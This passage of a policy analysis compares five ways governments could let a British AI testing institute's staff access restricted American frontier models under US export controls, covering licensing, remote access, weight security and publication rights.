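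Alfozan was a permanent resident, so export law did not count him as a foreign person, and a ban on foreign persons would not have changed his access. To exclude him, OpenAI would have needed a rule against Saudi citizens with green cards. Such a rule would have exposed the company to a discrimination claim and would not have stopped an American with the same recorder.

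## Five ways to grant allied access, compared on one case

An AI company can vet its own employees, but it knows much less about the people at a foreign testing institute. Governments have at least five ways to decide who at the institute gets access. They could exempt whole countries, approve particular organisations, license each person, allow only remote access, or sign an agreement that relies on security clearances. The differences are easiest to see if the same team applies under each design.

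### The team and what it wants

Suppose AISI puts ten permanent employees on a test. They want four things from an American developer: a new model with its safeguards off, a private biological test set, a copy of the weights, and the right to publish what they find. All ten are foreign persons, but the two American regimes assign them to different countries.

| Team member | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
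|---|---|---|
| Six people who have only ever been British | Britain | Britain |
| A British-Iranian who was born Iranian and later became British | Britain | Britain and Iran |
| An Indian citizen who later settled permanently in Britain | Britain | Britain and India |
| A Canadian on a work visa | Canada | Canada |
| A Briton who was born a Chinese citizen | Britain | Britain and China |

At present the team probably needs no American licence for the model, so the choice of design matters only if the United States restricts the model. Suppose the Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person to receive or use it, as it did in June, and that each design, taken in turn, is the only way round the requirement. Suppose also that the developer is willing to help, and that the test set contains information about ricin production that Americans may send to Britain without a licence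 under the EAR.

### An exception for whole countries

If the department exempted Britain and other close allies, all ten could start on the first day without an application. The Canadian would have access even if the exception left out Canada, because the EAR already let an authorised British employer share technology with permanent staff who are nationals only of close partners. People elsewhere, such as a tester in Warsaw whom the team wanted to consult, would be shut out.

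BIS tried this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The 18 allies that got easier terms for closed weights were also largely exempt from its licence requirement for advanced chips, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies outside the favoured group criticised the rule, in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI.

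The rule that removed these country tiers in November 2026 takes nearly the opposite approach to chips, naming places and customers that worry BIS. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, though recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

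BIS could still restore a country exception for models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use its temporary 0Y521 category to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know whether their models were covered, but BIS would still have to write an exception for Britain.

The weakness of this design is that a friendly country may contain organisations that Washington distrusts. Albergotti and Smith report American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecoms company, which an exception for South Korea would have covered.

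If the weights leaked from AISI, BIS could remove Britain from the exception without notice. But this would punish every British company for one institute's mistake, so the threat may not be very believable.

### A list of approved organisations

Lutnick's letter of 26 June used this design and named the approved organisations in an annex. If AISI were in such an annex, all ten would get access, but a biologist at a British university would not unless the university were listed too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter covered any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", so a listed organisation could apparently have received the weights as well as a login.

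Nobody can say how long AISI would wait. Lutnick approved the first organisations two weeks after the June order, but they were all American. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited more than three months for Mythos 5, although much of that delay came from its talks with Anthropic.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could remove AISI as easily as he added it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and other departments might get no chance to object. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "recurring flip-flopping" on the issue.

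This power would be useful after a leak, though. Removing one institute harms the United States much less than removing a country, so the threat is more believable and AISI has a stronger reason to guard its copy.

At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A diplomat quoted by The Jerusalem Post said the partners could be countries or companies, so the scheme could have followed either of these two designs.

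CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* accepts that cooperation with allies may be the only realistic solution, but warns that access would become a privilege Washington could remove at will and that allies would compete for a place on the list. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, objects on behalf of developers, arguing that the June order showed the government's review of new models was less voluntary than it seemed. It cites OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as an early effect.

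A list also makes it easy to give different partners different models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* expects allies to receive different capabilities on different terms. A weakened version might be tolerable for a bank that wants help with its software, but AISI would learn little from testing it about the model that Americans were using.

### A licence for each person

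The June letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic could provide the models to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). BIS accepts only one person per deemed-export application, so a strict version of this design would require ten applications. For a team in London, BIS could instead license one export to the institute and rely on the existing rules for employees abroad.

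The team would not be complete until BIS had decided the slowest of its ten applications. In 2025, BIS took an average of 62 days across all applications. The British-Iranian and the Briton born in China would probably wait longest and might be refused, because BIS would see their earlier citizenships in their files, though this is a guess. If someone left the team halfway through, the replacement would need a new licence.

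Weights fit this design badly because the people who run the institute's computers could also reach the file. AISI would have to get licences for those people or build a system they could maintain without being able to open the file. After a leak, investigators would have a short list of people to question, though the list wouldn't help them find an outside thief. BIS could also withdraw one person's access and let the rest of the test continue more easily than under any of the other designs.

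Just Security proposes to keep the individual judgement but avoid most of the applications. The government would publish a framework for vetting foreign employees, so that companies don't have to guess the rules from letters sent to their competitors. The proposal concerns people working for American labs, but AISI could apply the same checks to its own staff.

### Remote access with no transfer

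If the developer keeps the weights and gives the team a login, all ten members can use the model as soon as the developer opens their accounts. BIS's three opinions on cloud services support this arrangement because the customer receives no software. The June letter contradicts them, and no court has resolved the conflict.

Mayer Brown offers two readings of the letter. On the broad reading, any foreign use of an American AI service could require a licence. On the narrow one, BIS was trying to control what these particular models could do in an attack, and most foreign customers have little to worry about. AISI has more reason to worry than most customers even on the narrow reading, because a login with the safeguards off gives it the abilities that BIS was trying to control.

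There is no second copy of the weights to leak. Someone could steal a password, but the developer could cancel it, and the main remaining danger would come from any transcript of the model's answers. The developer could also cancel the whole team's access if its contract allowed, or the government could force it to. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice and its customers had none.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep the weights of an open model on their own machines in case a closed model becomes unavailable. This is good advice for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't help AISI, which cannot evaluate a closed model by testing a different one.

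OpenAI has reportedly suggested a version of this design to officials from the Five Eyes countries, with a safeguarded model for the public and a more permissive one for vetted government users. This account comes from *OpenAI Reportedly Pitched Five Eyes Officials on a Two-Track AI Access Model*, a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions of an Axios report based on unnamed sources. Tech Jacks Solutions found no official confirmation. The permissive version would meet the team's first request, but OpenAI would still decide how permissive it was.

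*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more ambitious arrangement, in which an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train a frontier model on shared computers. Users in member states could log in to the partnership's central system, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed organisation in each state to issue logins to local users. The paper justifies local copies on grounds of efficiency and faster responses, but a copy in Britain would also keep running if Washington cut off the central system.

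### An agreement between governments

No known agreement gives AISI a right to test American models, so nearly all the terms of this design are assumptions. The closest precedent for choosing people is the ITAR rule on classified material for Britain and Australia, which covers their citizens with another nationality if they hold a suitable clearance. An agreement written that way would admit all eight Britons once they were cleared, including those born in Iran and China, but would exclude the Indian and the Canadian. Individual licences would probably admit a different group of eight first.

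Negotiators could instead accept anyone the British government had cleared, and then all ten might get access. The United States already accepts such clearances for some technology held by foreign employers. Doing so here would make American security depend on British vetting, as intelligence-sharing already does.

Reaching an agreement could take years. Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021, and the licence exemption for defence trade among them came almost three years later. Once an agreement existed, AISI would not have to negotiate again for every model.

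Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest case for this approach. They want allies to seek standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access fails. They argue that a well-resourced country such as Britain can buy computers and train people but cannot buy continued access to American models, so its remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic. They also want producer governments to encourage AI companies to keep access open for allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident response teams, even when general access is cut.

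June was a single episode, and its worst effects ended within three weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly suggests that the order may be only the start of treating AI development as a security matter.

A harder objection is that the United States might not keep its promise. Woodward and Rogoyski largely concede this in their account of satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. An agreement with a notice period would still be better than a list that one official can change at any time, because breaking the agreement would harm the United States diplomatically.

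Allies would also have to offer something in return for access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that shared values and security interests are no longer enough for the Trump administration.

Australian writers have thought most about what to offer in exchange for access. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* recommends investing in data centres and specialised data while negotiating for access. The Strategist suggests letting American companies train models in Australia, which would relieve the American power grid but require a compromise on copyright. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns middle powers against assuming that frontier AI will always be available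 somewhere and against trying to build their own at any cost.

Smaller agreements might come sooner. War on the Rocks argues for including AUKUS partners in Genesis, a US government programme on AI for science, because separate national projects duplicate work. It criticises the current arrangement, in which American firms get structured access through research agreements while AUKUS partners have no equivalent, but acknowledges that current American priorities may make including them impossible.

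The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that years of joint operations kept trust between European and American cyber specialists strong despite the June restrictions. Those specialists would be the natural choice to run such an arrangement, even if their political leaders were quarrelling.

Governments will readily agree to exchange information, as Britain and Canada have shown. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, the two are renewing a partnership that includes sensitive reporting through Five Eyes channels and regular exchanges on testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The partnership doesn't give either country a right to an American model.

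### The four requests under each design

In the table, "law" means the answer follows from existing rules, and "assumed" means it depends on how a government would write or apply the design.

| Design | Model with safeguards off | Biological test set | Copy of the weights | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | All ten (assumed) | All ten (law) | All ten, with secure storage (assumed) | Yes, subject to the developer's contract (law) |
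| Approved organisations | All ten, if AISI is listed (assumed) | All ten (law) | All ten, if AISI is listed and the list covers copies (assumed) | Yes, subject to the contract and any terms of listing (assumed) |
| Licence for each person | Eight first; two later or never (assumed) | All ten (law) | Licensed people only, including computer staff (assumed) | Yes, within the licence conditions (assumed) |
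| Remote access | All ten (law before June 2026, now disputed) | All ten (law) | Nobody, by design | Yes, subject to the developer's contract (law) |
| Government agreement | Eight or ten, once cleared (assumed) | All ten (law); perhaps more sensitive sets too (assumed) | Eight or ten, at an approved site (assumed) | After review by one or both governments (assumed) |

The answer for the test set is almost the same in every row because it depends on what the questions reveal. If the set covered a germ modified for use as a weapon, AISI could need the State Department's approval instead, and the three colleagues with ties to Iran, India and China would need British clearances or further checks. Only an agreement that included the State Department could settle this in advance.

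The cell for remote use of the unguarded model matters most, because that kind of access was enough for Zero Energy, AISI's test on a simulated company network. Remote access serves the whole team quickly and leaves the weights where they are, but it can be withdrawn. A government agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing the login for the length of a test, say ninety days, unless the United States gave a written security reason to end it. The agreement would also have to bind the developer, which could otherwise withdraw the login for commercial reasons.

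A local copy of the weights would let AISI finish a test during a political dispute and study what happens inside the model, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal them from. An exception for whole countries is the worst option for managing this risk, because the US government might not know how many British organisations held copies.

Using the licensed local organisation described in the 2025 partnership proposal would be safer. One British site could hold the file under an agreement that set out who investigates a leak and how soon Britain must report it. The ten testers would log in to that site, and only a few cleared engineers could have direct access to the file. The extra risk would still be worth taking only if AISI showed that a particular test could not be done by remote access.

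Allies could most easily overlook the cell on publication under a government agreement. Clearances normally come with secrecy, and a government that provides access may want to approve the results before publication. If Washington could have blocked the Zero Energy report, British companies might have waited much longer for the NCSC's advice. An American veto could also protect an American developer from embarrassment.

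Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests a way to limit this danger, although her proposal concerns what the two institutes tell their counterparts in other countries. She would have them share some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. An access agreement could similarly let AISI publish its scores and general methods without permission, require secrecy for working attack code and instructions for weapons, and give the United States thirty days to object to anything in between, after which AISI should be free to publish.
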